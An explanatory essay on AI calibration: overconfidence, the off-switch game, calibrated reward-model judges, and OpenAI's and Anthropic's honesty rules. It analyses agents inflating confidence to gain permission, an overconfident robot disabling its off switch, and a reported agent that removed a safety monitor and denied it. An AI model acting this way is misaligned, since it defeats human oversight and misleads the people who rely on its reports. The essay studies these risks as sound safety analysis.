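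Subtle overconfidence is hard to detect. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence but is right 99% of the time makes ten times as many errors as that figure implies, yet it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 checks without an error. Where one error could be a disaster, a reviewer needs thousands of checks or some other reason to trust the agent's reported confidence. The agent also has an incentive to inflate that confidence if a high number gets it permission to act, as in the trilemma of Lovén and colleagues.

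### The off-switch game

A machine's uncertainty can inform a reviewer. Some researchers also hope that a machine that is unsure what people want will let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this with one robot and one human.

A robot aims to benefit a human but doesn't know whether the action it is considering would do so. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

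Suppose a good action is worth 10 to the human, a bad one −10, and switching off 0. The table shows the expected value of each choice, given the robot's beliefs. In the last column, the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
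| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

If the human never errs, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human stops exactly the actions that would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot has about the action's value. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At 99% it is only 0.1, so even a small drawback to asking, such as a delay, would be enough for the robot to act without asking.

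When the human is fallible, a robot facing these stakes prefers waiting to acting only if the human's error rate is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot waits when it is 70% sure the action is good, because the chance that it's bad is 30%, but bypasses the human when it is 95% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic human, who errs less when more is at stake. They think that bypassing the human is sometimes right, and that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

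The objection is that all these probabilities are the robot's own estimates. If it gives an action a 99% chance of being good, but only 70% of such actions are, it bypasses a human who errs 10% of the time. It expects a payoff of 9.8 but gets 4 on average, when waiting for the human would have given 6. The robot is honestly trying to help, but it disables the switch because it is overconfident about what people want. In the extreme case, it is certain that the action is good, so it attributes any attempt to stop it to human error, and no amount of protest can lower its confidence.

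Building in extra doubt is safer but lowers performance. A robot that gives an action a 70% chance when the truth is 99% waits for permission and gets 8.9 instead of 9.8. That loss is less than half of what the overconfident robot lost, but it is still an alignment tax, which a competitor could avoid by making its robot more confident.

Later work supports a weaker conclusion than the original hope. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first signals a preference, and the robot uses the signal to estimate what the human values. When the human has limited rationality, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone, but it isn't sufficient, because the robot may still trust the human's judgment too little.

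### Questions without an answer key

A scoring rule can train a model to be honest about its uncertainty only if someone can eventually check the answer, as with a person's birthday or whether it will rain tomorrow. Nobody can check the answer to many of the questions where people might most want this honesty, such as whether a policy will have left people better off in 2090 or whether it is fair to tax inheritances.

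The answers to long-run questions arrive too late to train on. Developers can instead grade a model's answers to shorter-term parts of those questions, such as how a policy will affect employment within a year. This helps to the extent that early results predict later ones, but the early results can't show how well they do so.

For a question of value, it isn't clear what event "70%" would refer to. A developer can score the model against people's verdicts, but the model then learns the probability that those people will agree with an answer, which may not be the probability that the answer is right. In an October version of its behaviour guidelines, OpenAI (2025) handled such questions without probabilities. It wanted models to give context and differing perspectives without taking a stance on most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, but to say clearly that fundamental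 human rights violations, such as slavery, are wrong.

The remaining hope is that a model that learns calibration on checkable questions will also apply it to questions that can't be checked. Experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Damani and colleagues gave some evidence that calibration transfers to unfamiliar subjects. But their models remained badly calibrated on some of the new material, and researchers could detect this only because they had the answers.

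Calibration may also transfer less well to uncheckable questions than to unfamiliar checkable ones. Developers can reward calibration only on questions they can check, so the reward doesn't constrain confidence on the rest, just as training that rewards only correctness doesn't constrain confidence on any question. A model that can tell the two kinds apart could be well calibrated on arithmetic and say "95%" on every uncheckable question without losing any reward. Whether models do this is unknown. The closest available test is to leave whole subjects out of the calibration training, ideally hard ones where feedback is rare, and then grade the model on them. A good result would justify some trust in the model's confidence on uncheckable questions, though less than direct evidence would.

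### Reward models that give calibrated probabilities

A developer without an answer key can have a second model judge the answers. Such judges are usually overconfident. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tried to build one that isn't. Both work for FuturixAI, which made the judge.

The judge is a language model of about 26 billion parameters that reads a problem and a response and, without writing any text, gives a probability that the final answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges often favour one position. They then adjust the probability with a two-parameter formula, fitted to 1,024 answers already marked right or wrong, and use the result as the reward.

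They used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B on math problems and compared it with other rewards on MATH-500. The plain judge in the table starts from the same base model but takes its probability from its next-word predictions.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Plain judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key without seeing it, at least on this test and in a single training run. It also stayed fairly well calibrated as the model in training changed, with an expected calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the plain judge. Its average reward never exceeded the share of correct answers, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit it. Its lead in accuracy over the plain judge is small enough to be chance. The judge is also about fifteen times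 larger than the model it trained, so some of the benefit may come from training a weaker model with a stronger one.

The method's weak point is hard problems, where the judge was overconfident. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's second experiment, on 1,758 problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the judge gave the answers a 28% chance of being right on average, but only 17% were right. The trained model scored 74.1% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% when the answer key was used, though that gap could be chance. In a separate test on code, only 74% of the answers that the judge rated above 90% were right before calibration. Fitting the formula to 100 marked code answers lowered the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09.

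These experiments used the judge only to reward right answers, but a developer could also use it to reward honest confidence. If the developer penalized the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the judge's probability, the model would learn to state 28% confidence in its answers to the hard problems. It would look perfectly calibrated when measured against the judge, although only 17% of those answers are right.

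Agnihotri and Kapoor could detect the judge's error because they had the answer key and logged it throughout. They propose to correct the error with about a hundred marked answers to hard problems. This takes little effort in mathematics, but questions of value or long-run consequence have no marked answers for fitting the formula or checking whether it has gone wrong. Calibrated judges can therefore do much more with a few marked answers, but they still need some.

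### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both call for honest uncertainty. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite an earlier version, in which OpenAI preferred that the model express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. This preference sets no threshold, so the model still has to judge how much doubt is worth mentioning.

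A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers the situation in the off-switch game. It requires the model to support human oversight, correction and shutdown (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. This rule applies however sure the model is of what people want, so it avoids the main weakness of the off-switch argument, provided that training makes the model obey it.

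The October 2025 version treated honesty as a default that explicit instructions could override. A developer could tell a model to hide which system it was built on, and OpenAI listed "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as an acceptable reply, even though the instructions had told the model the answer. This makes oversight harder, because an overseer can't tell from the reply alone whether the doubt is real.

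*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence. Anthropic also warns in the document that Claude's behaviour might not always match it, and promises to report the differences it finds.

OpenAI similarly admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial was a false report about an action, not a miscalibrated probability, but both can mislead a reviewer who relies on an agent's word.

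Such documents affect the selection argument only if somebody measures whether models follow them. OpenAI has begun to do this, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests of how well its models follow the Spec. If developers keep the versions that do well on tests of honesty, selection starts to favour honesty, at least the kinds that a grader can recognise.

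### A fault of evaluation or a lasting pressure

Kalai and colleagues think the problem has a "straightforward" fix, which is for the main tests to penalise confident errors more than doubt. They have good evidence that scoring matters, since the models they tested abstained more when the question stated a penalty for errors.

People who expect lasting pressure can accept all of this but point out that tests are only one of the things that reward confidence. Raters and users often like a sure tone, agents may gain freedom to act by claiming certainty, and no test can catch a false claim of 95% confidence on a question whose answer can't be checked. A developer who gives way to these pressures a little at a time can end up with a dishonest model without ever deciding to build one. The toy market above also shows that a small penalty for honesty is enough to have this effect if it lasts. But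 false confidence does more harm as companies hand more work to AI agents, and the customers it harms have a reason to look for honest models.

If the main tests start to penalise errors, those who mainly blame evaluation for overconfidence would expect models to become less overconfident in ordinary use as well, while those who think other pressures matter more would expect improvement mostly on questions that look like a test. Researchers could find out which view is right by asking models the same questions twice, once in the format of a benchmark and once in the middle of an ordinary conversation.
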